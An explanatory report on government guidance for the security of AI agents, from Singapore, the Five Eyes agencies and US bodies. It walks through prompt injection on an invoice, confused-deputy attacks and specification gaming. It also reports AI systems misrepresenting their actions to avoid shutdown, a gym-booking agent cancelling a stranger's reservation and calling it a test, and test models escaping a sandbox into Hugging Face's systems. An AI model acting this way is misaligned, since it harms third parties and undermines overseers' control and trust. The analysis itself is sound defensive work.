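# What governments have said about the safety and security of AI agents

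## What an AI agent is, and which governments have issued guidance

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model plans and takes actions through software tools, without a human directing each step. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. In an agent, ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database, sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. Governments mostly call this "agentic AI" or an "agentic AI system".

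Companies already use agents as coding assistants, in customer service and for routine office work, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). This document, the Singapore framework for short, is one of the three main pieces of official guidance on agents. Another is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote together. This report calls it the Five Eyes guidance, after the five countries' intelligence alliance. One of the six agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 in a bulletin, cited here as CISA (2026).

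On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, issued the newest of the three, a set of ten voluntary "Key Practices" for developers whose agents do things during training or testing that nobody asked for, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The common worry is that an agent may act on a mistake, for example by transferring money out of an account, before anyone can step in. With a chatbot, a person still has to decide whether to act on a wrong answer.

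### How an agent pays an invoice

Suppose a pump maker sets up an agent to pay its suppliers. The firm is the operator, which means it runs the agent and sets its task, permissions and limits. The agent starts when an email arrives with an invoice for 400 valves at $12 each, $4,800 in all.

The software first gives the model a text containing the firm's standing instructions (pay invoices that match an order and a delivery, refer anything odd to the accounts office), the text of the invoice, and a list of available tools with a short description of each. The model responds with text, usually a rough plan followed by a request, in a fixed format, to use one tool with particular inputs. Here the request is to look up order 7316. Nothing has happened in the firm's accounts yet, because the model can only produce text.

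The harness does the rest. It is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The harness checks whether the agent may make this request, queries the purchasing system and adds the answer to the text. The model then runs again on that text and produces its next request. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness stops the loop.

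The order matches the invoice, but the warehouse recorded only 380 valves, so the model next requests an email to the supplier about the missing twenty. The supplier sends a corrected invoice for $4,560, the figures now agree, and the model requests the payment. Nobody at the firm wrote a rule for short deliveries. A human clerk might well have read "refer anything odd" differently and gone to the accounts office, and the instruction allows either response. Firms want agents because of this latitude, which is also why an operator cannot list in advance everything its agent will do.

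"Harness" is a programmers' word, and official usage varies. The Key Practices have developers monitor four layers: the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, as a security company's chief operating officer notes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. IMDA instead lists the harness's parts separately.

Tools come first among those parts because they determine what an agent can access and change. The pump maker's agent has four tools, for orders, delivery records, email and payments. The first two only read information. The other two can change something, and the payment tool also reaches outside the firm. A newer kind of agent has a computer and browser as its tool, and can scroll, click and type to do anything a person could do on the same computer. IMDA points out that this greatly widens what the agent can reach, since nobody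 has to build a connection to each system first. Developers who do build connections increasingly use shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which links agents to one another.

The harness also has to supply memory, since the model keeps nothing from one run to the next. Short-term memory is the growing record of the current task. Long-term memory might hold a note that this supplier always bills in two parts. Whatever comes from memory or from a tool goes into the model's context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. The Five Eyes guidance treats this as a weakness because the firm's orders and a stranger's invoice reach the model in the same context window.

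An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent. The invoice agent might call a sub-agent whose only job is to compare the supplier's bank details with the firm's register. IMDA describes three simple arrangements. In a sequence, each agent passes its output to the next, so one might read the invoice, the next match it and the last pay it. Under a supervisor, a coordinating agent calls on specialists when it needs them. In a swarm, several agents work at once and hand work to each other as needed. Splitting the work improves security, because the firm can let the bank-details agent read the register and nothing else. But some systems create sub-agents on their own, as the Five Eyes agencies note, and the operator does not always see these chains of delegation.

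IMDA's January list of parts ended about there. Version 1.5, published in May 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies, added the parts that restrict an agent: access controls, filters on inputs and outputs, requirements for human approval, and logs. At the pump maker, the harness might include an approval point that holds any payment above $4,000 until someone in accounts agrees. Listing this as a core component makes sense for a government that wants companies to treat safeguards as part of the agent, even though the agent would still run without it.

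### Three definitions, and a chatbot that can only search

IMDA says there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. Its working description, adapted from the *International AI Safety Report*, is that agents plan, make decisions and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. It gives searching the web and creating files as examples of actions. IMDA notes that software agents that follow fixed rules have existed for a long time, but its framework covers only agents that run on generative models.

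The Five Eyes agencies define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. They say such systems differ from earlier uses of language models in four ways: their objectives may be underspecified, they act autonomously, their behaviour is directed at a goal, and they make long-term plans. They also say an agent has inputs, measurable goals, a statistical model, privileges, tools and a way for its designer to measure performance, all of which the invoice agent has.

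In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for information on agent security. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* gives the shortest description of an agent system, as one that can plan and take autonomous actions "that impact real-world systems or environments". According to Collins (2026), in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, NIST adds in the request itself that people can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. NIST asked about the dangers that appear when a model's output drives other programs, and set aside the flaws that agents share with other software. It named hostile data that the model reads, tampered models, and models that do harm without an attacker.

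All three definitions exclude plain chatbots. If an employee pastes the valve invoice into a chatbot and asks whether it looks right, the chatbot only replies with text, and a person decides whether to pay.

They exclude fixed automation for a different reason. For years, many firms have run scripts that compare order, delivery and invoice, pay when all three agree, and send everything else to a clerk. Such a script has real authority to act, but a programmer wrote every branch of it beforehand, so if it finds 380 valves instead of 400, it always sends the invoice to a clerk. IMDA observes that most agents in companies are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The pump maker could therefore leave the matching to a script and use the model only for invoices that fail to match. For repetitive tasks, the Five Eyes agencies want organisations to consider other solutions as well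 as agents, including dropping low-value processes altogether, because the alternatives may carry less risk.

A chatbot whose only tool is web search is harder to classify. Suppose an employee asks it whether a supplier has changed its name. In the simplest design, the software runs one search for every question and gives the model the results. The model plans nothing and the process takes one step, so the chatbot doesn't meet even IMDA's description. In a more common design, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for, and whether to search again after reading the first results. This chatbot fits IMDA's description, because it takes several steps toward a goal and IMDA counts a web search as an action. It fits NIST's wording poorly, because looking up a company name doesn't change anything in the world. It may or may not fit the Five Eyes definition, since it has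 a tool, a goal and some autonomy, but hardly a long-term plan.

The search-only chatbot can still do harm, though NIST's wording could suggest otherwise. If it can also read the firm's contracts, a web page with hidden instructions might get it to put contract prices into its next search query, which would reveal them to whoever runs the site that receives it. NIST's own list of dangers starts with models that read hostile data, which a model can do without the power to change anything. The fixed payment script has a similar problem if someone adds a language model to copy the bank account number from each invoice. The model chooses no steps, and nobody would call the result an agent, but hidden text on an invoice could still change the number the model copies, and the script would then send the payment to the wrong account.

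IMDA uses two separate measures, which are more useful than asking whether or not a system is an agent. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is how far it can choose its own way to the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The payment script has a large action-space and no autonomy, while the search chatbot has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy. The invoice agent has a good deal of both, and these agencies had systems like it in mind.

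### Basic security terms

Most of the vocabulary in the guidance is deliberately older than language models. The Five Eyes agencies argue that AI systems are IT systems and that organisations should manage them within their existing security frameworks. They also admit that rules made for human users do not always carry over to agents. Five terms come up constantly in the guidance.

A credential is something a user or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a secret key, or a token (a string of characters that a system issues and later accepts as proof). The pump maker's payment tool needs one to log in to the bank. The lazy solution is to give it the finance director's login. The bank will then record the agent's payments as the finance director's, and the agent will be able to do anything the finance director can.

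The alternative is to give the agent its own verifiable identity, called an agent identity, with credentials that the operator can limit, log and revoke. The Five Eyes agencies want every agent to have one, and want its credentials to expire when the job is complete so that stolen credentials soon stop working.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The invoice agent has to read orders and deliveries and request payments to existing suppliers, but it should not be able to add a supplier or edit bank details, because its task requires neither. The Five Eyes agencies give two examples of firms breaking this rule: a calendar bot that can see all meetings, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

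Zero trust is a way of designing networks so that no person or program gets access merely for already being inside. The system checks who is making each request, what they want, and whether the rules currently allow it. This matters for agents because some software checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who later takes over a component gets whatever access was approved then. NIST has a standard on zero trust, and the Five Eyes agencies refer operators to it.

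A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its operator had given it. For example, an attacker could write in white on a white background at the foot of the valve invoice that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to the account below. The model gets the firm's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. Security specialists call it indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text somewhere and waits for an agent to read it.

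The terms are easier to tell apart in an example that uses them together. Hidden text may well cause the model to request a payment to a thief, but if the agent's privileges let it pay only accounts in the register, the harness blocks the payment.

### The main documents, and which came first

The oldest document is from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, a separate body from IMDA. In October 2025, the agency published a draft addendum to its guidelines on securing AI (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI*, 2025). The addendum shows system owners how to map an agent's workflow and find where an attacker could get in. Its worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

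The addendum has probably been final since 17 June 2026. IMDA still cited it as a draft in the edition of its framework updated on 5 June. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), published on 17 June, describes the consultation as over and the addendum as ready to read alongside the 2024 guidelines. A line near the top of the page still says "for public consultation", but this appears to be left over from the draft stage.

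NIST began with a request for information, which appeared on 7 January 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST published its own notice five days later, and comments closed on 9 March. During the comment period, NIST set up a programme of work, which it describes on its page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

| Document | Issuer | Date | Intended reader | Status in early December 2026 |
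|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addendum on securing agentic AI | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Draft 22 October 2025; current page 17 June 2026 | Owners of AI systems | Consultation over; in use as guidance |
| Request for information on securing AI agent systems | NIST (CAISI) | 7 January 2026; NIST's notice 12 January | Developers, deployers, security researchers | Closed 9 March 2026 |
| Singapore framework | IMDA | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May, updated 5 June | Organisations that want to deploy agents, their own or a supplier's | Guidance, open to further revision |
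| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | 17 February 2026 | Industry, standards bodies, open-source developers | Programme of work; its guidelines are to be voluntary |
| Five Eyes guidance | Six agencies, among them the Australian Signals Directorate | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Guidance |
| Key Practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | 16 October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary |

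Several of these documents have been described as the first of their kind. When Singapore's digital minister launched the framework at Davos, her ministry (MDDI) called it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Another Singaporean agency had published its draft addendum three months earlier. The ministry's claim is defensible if it rests on the word "comprehensive", since the addendum was a draft and dealt only with security, while the framework also covers responsibility within the company and staff training. A business partner quoted in the same release omits that word and calls the framework the first authoritative resource on the specific risks of agents, which is harder to defend.

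The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* makes the same claim for the Key Practices, calling them the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agentic AI. This is wrong. By October 2026, the draft of the Singapore addendum was almost a year old, and two of the three agencies behind the Key Practices, CISA and the NSA, had co-written the Five Eyes guidance in May. The Key Practices do have a narrower subject than any earlier document in the table, which is what a developer should do when an agent gets past its limits during training or testing.

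A document's intended audience matters more than its place in the sequence. IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies wrote for companies like the pump maker. The Key Practices are mainly for the companies that build the most capable models, and CISA singles out systems that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. The executive writing in TechRadar objects that this leaves out the organisations that such agents have broken into, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His point about third parties holds, although he sells security services to such organisations and himself quotes the document's remark that the practices "may also apply to deployers".

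Unlike the other entries in the table, NIST's initiative does not yet give operators any instructions. NIST wants people to adopt agents with confidence, and wants agents to act securely for their users and work with one another across different companies' systems. It also wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so the programme serves trade policy as well as security. The work has three parts. First, NIST will hold technical meetings and look for gaps in existing standards, then write voluntary guidelines from which industry can develop its own, and it will try to keep the US in the lead at international standards bodies. Second, it will work with the National Science Foundation to support open protocols of the kind that connect agents to tools. Third, it will do its own research on how agents prove their identity and how to test their security.

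The early results are mostly consultations. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a paper on agent identity and authorisation in February. NIST called it a concept paper and took comments until 2 April, though IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes it as setting out best practices. In the same article, David Soto, the security chief at the software company Trellix, describes the US government's efforts as "barely starting". He is arguably right about NIST's guidance for ordinary operators of agents. NIST plans to adapt its main guide to incident response and to write further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

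Data-protection regulators have begun to write about agents too. *Agentic AI*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, reports a note by the French regulator CNIL on agents and personal data, and mentions commentary from its British and Spanish counterparts. These regulators approach agents through privacy law and focus on what happens to people's data when an agent handles it, whereas the cyber agencies focus first on attackers.

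### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The full title of the Key Practices is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, and it calls agents "SI agents". The Key Practices do not use "super intelligence" in its usual AI research sense of a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

The wording comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the same day presents "Super Intelligence" as a replacement for the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating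 era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "SI" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute, so an SI agent is an AI agent at any level of ability. The Key Practices use "highly capable" when they refer to especially powerful systems.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties. The President has since written that the White House regards anyone who keeps saying "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. For anyone following the guidance, the main effect is on names. CAISI, which issued January's request for information, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its partner at the NSA is the Super Intelligence Security Center. Agencies need not alter older documents, so the Five Eyes guidance still uses "AI" throughout,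 and a search for US advice on "AI agents" can easily turn up the May document and miss the October one. The Vanguard USA calls the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 the "SI Action Plan", while ExecutiveGov uses the original name.

"SI agent" and "AI agent" may not remain equivalent. The order justifies the new term by the abilities of today's most advanced systems, even though its definition covers every AI system in the statute. It also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects those abilities. Arnold & Porter note that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public, and that only Congress can change the statute. If Congress did adopt a definition based on ability, "SI agent" could come to mean something narrower than "AI agent", and the pump maker's invoice system might no longer count as an SI agent.

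## The risks that governments name

The agencies largely agree on what can go wrong with AI agents. Their lists of risks look different mainly because they group them differently. The Five Eyes agencies group risks mostly by where the weakness lies in the system, Singapore by the resulting harm, and NIST by the source of the threat.

### The five categories of the Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a national edition of the same text, keeps all five. The text illustrates each category with an invented scenario. The agencies call privilege a key concern, but they do not rank the categories or say how often the problems occur. Their list is therefore a checklist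 rather than an estimate of how dangerous agents are.

Privilege risks arise from the access that an organisation gives its agent. The agencies list "privilege compromise" among these risks and use the phrase for any agent that has more access than its function needs, even if nobody has broken in. This can happen because someone set the agent up wrongly or because it inherited a role. The problem can also spread between agents. If agent A fully trusts agent B, whoever takes over B can steer A too.

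The same category covers stolen identities. An attacker can steal an agent's credentials more easily when a firm never changes them, stores them insecurely or shares one set among several agents. The attacker's commands then appear to come from the agent. Detection software may not flag them for some time, because its model of normal behaviour includes the agent's usual actions.

In the scenario for privilege, a procurement agent has broad access to the finance system, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its job, so no alarm goes off. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone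 with little access gets a program with a lot of access to act for them. At the pump maker, a warehouse temp with no authority to make payments might do this by asking the invoice agent to settle a bill.

Design and configuration risks come from how people build and set up the system. The agencies list outside components that bring more access than anyone reviewed, permission checks that run only at start-up, weak barriers between agents' environments, and incomplete or outdated lists of what an agent may use. In their scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review, and an attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on permissions from start-up, the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The barriers between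 this agent and the ones that handle billing and refunds are weak, so the attacker reaches those too and takes data and money.

This risk is hard to tell apart from a privilege risk, since both scenarios involve a compromised add-on and too much access. But the fixes differ, because the procurement agent should have had less access, while the support agent may have needed all of its access. In the support agent's case, the software should have checked that access at every request and kept the agents separate.

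Behaviour risks are the ways in which agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. This is the widest category, and it holds four rather different things:

- Agents may pursue a goal in a way that nobody intended.
- They may act in ways that people would call deceptive. The agencies say that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown, or concealed vulnerabilities that they found, and that agents may behave differently when an evaluation is under way.
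- They may turn out to have abilities that no designer planned, or chain tools together in an unforeseen order, so that a small error becomes a large one.
- Attackers may manipulate them, through prompt injection, through "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or through corrupted training data. A hijacked agent then resembles a corrupt employee, with legitimate access and a normal appearance.

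The scenario for behaviour risks is an odd choice. An organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group and someone may later need the logs as evidence. This is another confused deputy, and it would fit just as well under privilege. It also involves an attacker, whereas the most distinctive feature of behaviour risks is that they can occur without one.

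Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. An attacker can send inputs that use up a system's computing time, memory or quota of calls to other services, which the agencies call a sponge attack. Agents more often choose tools with persuasive text descriptions, which gives well-described bad tools an advantage. Someone can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Agents may send messages over insecure channels, where an attacker can read, alter or replay them. An agent system also gathers user requests, company documents and secret keys in one place, which makes it a more attractive target than any of them alone.

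Accountability risks arise when it is hard to find out afterwards what happened. In the agencies' scenario, several agents share the work of approving payments. One plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the payment, and each sees only part of the task. A wrong payment goes out, and the logs are fragmented. Running the task again may not help, because an agent can act differently when given the same prompt. Even complete logs can be so long and repetitive that the important line is hard to find. Tools also sometimes act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

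The agencies also put accuracy problems in this category, specifically hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. They treat it as a problem of tracing because an agent may mix what it looked up with what its model learned in training, and its output often doesn't show the person checking it which parts have a source.

### Specification gaming

An agent games its specification when it finds a shortcut that satisfies the goal as stated but goes against what the person wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots.

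Suppose an agent is judged on a server's uptime, and updates take the server down for ten minutes in a 30-day month. Installing the updates limits uptime to about 99.98%, while skipping them allows 100%. Because uptime doesn't measure security, the insecure server scores higher. An agent can choose to skip the updates without any fault in its reasoning, and a more capable agent may find this shortcut sooner.

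Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies describe measurable goals, such as "minimise downtime for this server", as a normal attribute of an agent. That goal is nearly the same as the one that goes wrong in their example. Any operator could write it without mentioning updates, because a human administrator would take for granted that they stay on.

The gap between goal and intention can arise in training or in use. In training, a developer who wants working software may reward a model for passing a test, and the model may learn to pass tests without producing software that works. In use, an operator may leave out a condition that seemed too obvious to mention. In both cases, the usual performance figures are a poor guide because the agent does well on the figure it is gaming.

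The agencies list two related problems. Over-optimisation means pursuing a legitimate goal to an extreme when nobody has enforced a limit. Misinterpretation means taking an ambiguous instruction in the wrong sense. The pump maker could face both of these as well as gaming. If it judged its invoice agent by the share of invoices paid within a day, the agent might approve short deliveries to keep the figure up (gaming), pay every bill weeks before it was due (over-optimisation), or read "refer anything odd" as covering only suspected fraud (misinterpretation). Better wording would prevent misinterpretation more reliably than gaming, because there is always another condition the operator has not thought to write down.

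### How one agent's error spreads

IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent hallucinates an inventory figure and the agents after it order too much or too little stock. It calls this a cascading effect.

At the pump maker, for example, a stock agent might report 40 valves when the warehouse has 400. A second agent, instructed to keep 400 in stock, then orders 360. The supplier delivers them and sends an invoice for $4,320. The invoice agent finds that the order, delivery and invoice agree. Because the payment is above $4,000, the harness holds it for someone in accounts, who looks at the same three documents and approves it. The firm now has 760 valves. Every check worked, but the documents agreed because they all resulted from the same wrong stock figure, which nobody compared with the actual stock.

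A language model that lacks a figure may well make up a believable one, and the next agent receives it with no sign that it might be wrong. Ordinary software can also pass on a wrong number, but it often fails visibly, with an error message or a blank field.

The Five Eyes agencies build their structural scenario on this, and add an attacker halfway through. A small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them replan repeatedly and hand vague subtasks to one another, until the traffic strains the system. Parts of it fail, and some agents fill the gaps with hallucinated results that others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends back harmful instructions that compromise a second agent. That agent exploits the others' trust to spread false information and get at sensitive data. The agencies stress that no single bug explains the outcome. The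 scenario depends on many things going wrong together, and the agencies cite no real case of the whole sequence, but they list each step separately as a risk.

Agents can also cause problems together when none of them has made a mistake. IMDA's example is a factory where some agents manage machines and others manage inventory, and their combined decisions favour one machine so heavily that a bottleneck forms. Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework has a separate section on such problems. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a vendor's breakdown of that version, divides them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In a conflict, a support agent might issue refunds that a revenue-protection agent then blocks. In collusion, pricing agents might converge on higher prices without anyone telling them to. The Five Eyes agencies say much less about these problems.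 They mention under behaviour that interactions between agents can become unstable, and under structure that people understand these dynamics poorly.

The revised framework also treats system complexity and the use of other companies' agents as factors that make a risk more likely to occur, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). If the pump maker added a fourth agent, it would therefore have a reason to reassess the first three.

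### Singapore's harms and NIST's threats

IMDA says the risks of agents are familiar, because agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both, but it thinks these risks show up in different places. When a chatbot hallucinates, it produces a false sentence, while an agent may make a bad plan or try to call a tool that does not exist.

Its main list therefore classifies what people end up suffering. There are five types of harm:

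- *Erroneous actions* are plain mistakes, such as a medical appointment on the wrong date.
- *Unauthorised actions* fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires.
- *Biased or unfair actions* include skewed hiring decisions, grants or choices of supplier.
- *Data breaches* cover both the exposure and the manipulation of sensitive data, whether an attacker exploited the agent or the agent failed to recognise the data as sensitive.
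- *Disruption to connected systems* includes deleting a company's live code or flooding another system with requests.

NIST's January request for information lists three sources of threat. The first is hostile data that reaches a sound model from outside. The second is a model that is already insecure when the agent starts work, for instance because someone poisoned its training data. The third is a model that does harm without an attacker, for example through specification gaming or by pursuing misaligned objectives.

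The table puts seven events through all three lists. The classifications are this report's own.

| Event | Five Eyes agencies: where is the weakness? | IMDA: what harm results? | NIST: where does the threat come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on an invoice diverts a payment | Behaviour, and privilege if the agent could pay any account | Unauthorised action | Hostile data |
| A model with poisoned training data favours one supplier | Behaviour | Biased or unfair action | Insecure model |
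| An agent turns off security updates to raise uptime | Behaviour | Unauthorised action, if anyone had set that limit | Misaligned objectives |
| A thief pays himself with an agent's stolen key | Privilege | Unclear, since the agent itself did nothing | Set aside as common to other software |
| A made-up stock figure leads to surplus orders | Structure, and accountability for the false figure | Erroneous action | No clear place |
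| A hiring agent marks down one group of applicants, with no attacker involved | Touched on only as "amplified bias" | Biased or unfair action | No clear place |
| Nobody can find out which agent approved a wrong payment | Accountability | Not a type of harm; handled under human responsibility | No clear place |

Only hostile manipulation of the agent fits easily into all three lists. The gaps mostly come from the lists' different purposes. NIST asked about security, so unfair hiring and surplus valves were outside its question. IMDA wants managers to think about consequences, but knowing that an "unauthorised action" has occurred doesn't tell a manager whether to change a password, a prompt or a supplier. The Five Eyes categories are the most useful for deciding what to repair, but they are almost no help to an applicant whom an agent has treated unfairly. A firm that used only one list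 would miss something, but the Five Eyes and IMDA lists together would cover all seven rows.

### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a case that tests these categories. A Melbourne man, named only as Andrew, was experimenting with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. The model was Anthropic's Claude, and Willison (2026) gives the version as Opus 4.6. Andrew asked it to book him into a popular morning class at his gym.

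According to Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*, the agent examined the gym's API, the channel through which programs send requests to the booking system. The website showed members a limit on how far ahead they could book, but the booking system did not enforce it, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*. The agent could therefore book well past the limit. Accounts differ on the details. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* gives the advance booking period as both "months" and "several weeks", and in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* the agent only offered Andrew the early places.

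Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It sent the system a request to cancel the reservation of the person in first place. The request went through, and Andrew moved up to third. The agent described the cancellation to him as a test. When he asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't and that they would have to rejoin the list themselves. He then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

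Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that specialists compared the flaw to Broken Object Level Authorization, a well-known flaw in which a system may check that a user has logged in but not that the record they want to change is theirs. A sound system would check whether the person asking had made the reservation, and refuse if they hadn't.

The evidence for this story is thin. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) presents it as a real instance of something he used to describe in talks as hypothetical. Two readers commented on his post that the story comes from someone with a commercial interest in AI, since Andrew's employer sells AI products to businesses. The software supplier told ABC News that it did not discuss specific security matters. But the flaw is common, and the behaviour resembles what AI companies have disclosed from their own tests. Axios'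 *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) makes the same comparison. The story is plausible, and the Australian government took it seriously enough to respond within a day.

In that response, published on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classifies the case under goal misalignment and names specification gaming, which puts it in the behaviour category. The label is only partly right, because an agent that games its specification achieves the goal as stated, and this one left Andrew third when he had asked about being first. He had also asked a question, which the agent treated as an order. Misinterpretation of an ambiguous request, which the May guidance lists next to specification gaming, describes the cancellation at least as well.

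The incident arguably fits other categories too. The missing check at the gym is the kind of fault that the May guidance lists under design and configuration, although it was in someone else's system rather than the agent's. Privilege fits to the extent that Andrew's agent could send the booking system any request. In Singapore's terms, the cancellation was probably an unauthorised action, although Andrew had never told the agent the limits of its authority. NIST's third source, harm without adversarial input, fits easily.

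The category matters because each one calls for a different fix by a different person. If the problem is design, the gym's supplier has to add the missing checks. That would stop every agent and every dishonest gym-goer from using this flaw, but Andrew could not have added the checks himself, and his agent could still find a different flaw on the next website. If the problem is privilege, Andrew should have given the agent a narrower tool that could only make and view his own bookings. This would have worked, but he would have lost the open-ended access that makes OpenClaw appealing. If the problem is behaviour, that suggests requiring approval before the agent changes anything, or using a model that is better at recognising what its user would object to. Requiring approval would have protected the stranger only if Andrew had read the request and refused it.

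The Australian Signals Directorate's advice was broader than its own label, which a gym could have read as covering only other people's assistants. It told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do, particularly where other users may be affected. It told organisations with online services to expect agents to find flaws quickly and at scale, and it told software developers to scan their code and authenticate users properly.

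### Whether agents belong within ordinary cybersecurity

The Five Eyes agencies argue that agents should be handled within existing cybersecurity frameworks. They say AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT systems, and that AI risks become harder to separate from other risks as firms build AI into ordinary processes. The frameworks also contain proven principles, such as overlapping layers of defence, identity management, continuous monitoring and planned responses to incidents. The agencies think these reasons apply especially to agents, because autonomy can amplify conventional risks.

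The argument is convincing for most of their list. Stolen keys, stale permissions, malicious add-ons and unprotected messages are old problems, and a firm that put a new "AI safety" team in charge of its agents might easily overlook what its security team already knew.

Behaviour risks are hard to address with existing defences, because much of cybersecurity assumes an adversary. If an agent turns off updates to raise uptime, authentication does not help, because the agent is what it claims to be. Filters for malicious input find nothing, because the instruction came from the operator. Intrusion detection software also finds nothing, because there is no intruder and the server is running well.

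Least privilege helps, because an agent without permission to change the update settings cannot switch updates off. But an agent whose job includes scheduling updates needs that permission, and can use it to postpone each update indefinitely. The operator could have separate software raise an alarm whenever a server goes two weeks without a patch. This is ordinary IT practice and would work, but somebody has to think of the rule first, and specification gaming is by nature a shortcut that nobody thought of. Conventional controls can limit how much harm a misdirected agent does, but they do little to establish whether an action the agent is allowed to take is one its operator would want.

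Some of the agencies' recommendations would require security teams to learn machine learning and safety engineering, although the agencies present them all as part of security practice. To detect specification gaming, they suggest adversarial testing and reward modelling, a way of training AI systems on judgments of which behaviour is better. Few corporate security teams do this kind of machine-learning work. The agencies also say that analysing a system component by component is insufficient for agents, and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Its users start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause them, even in a system where every part works as its designer intended.

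Security has always dealt with insiders as well as outsiders. Firms have long used permissions, backups and logs to guard against authorised employees who delete the wrong folder or take shortcuts, which explains why those measures still work on agents. But the comparison with employees fails on motive. An employee who is tempted to disable updates knows that a manager may find out and that they could lose their job. Nobody has shown that an agent responds dependably to such prospects, so security depends more on controls that block the action itself.

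The Five Eyes claim is stronger for organisations whose systems agents may enter than for those that run the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the cyber abilities of several models with their usual safeguards deliberately turned off. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported on 24 July that the models got out of the test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to look for the test's solution. OpenAI had no attacker to repel, but Hugging Face had an intruder, and for an organisation in that position it makes little difference whether the intruder is a criminal or someone's misdirected software. The same is true of the gym, where one conventional check would have blocked the cancellation.

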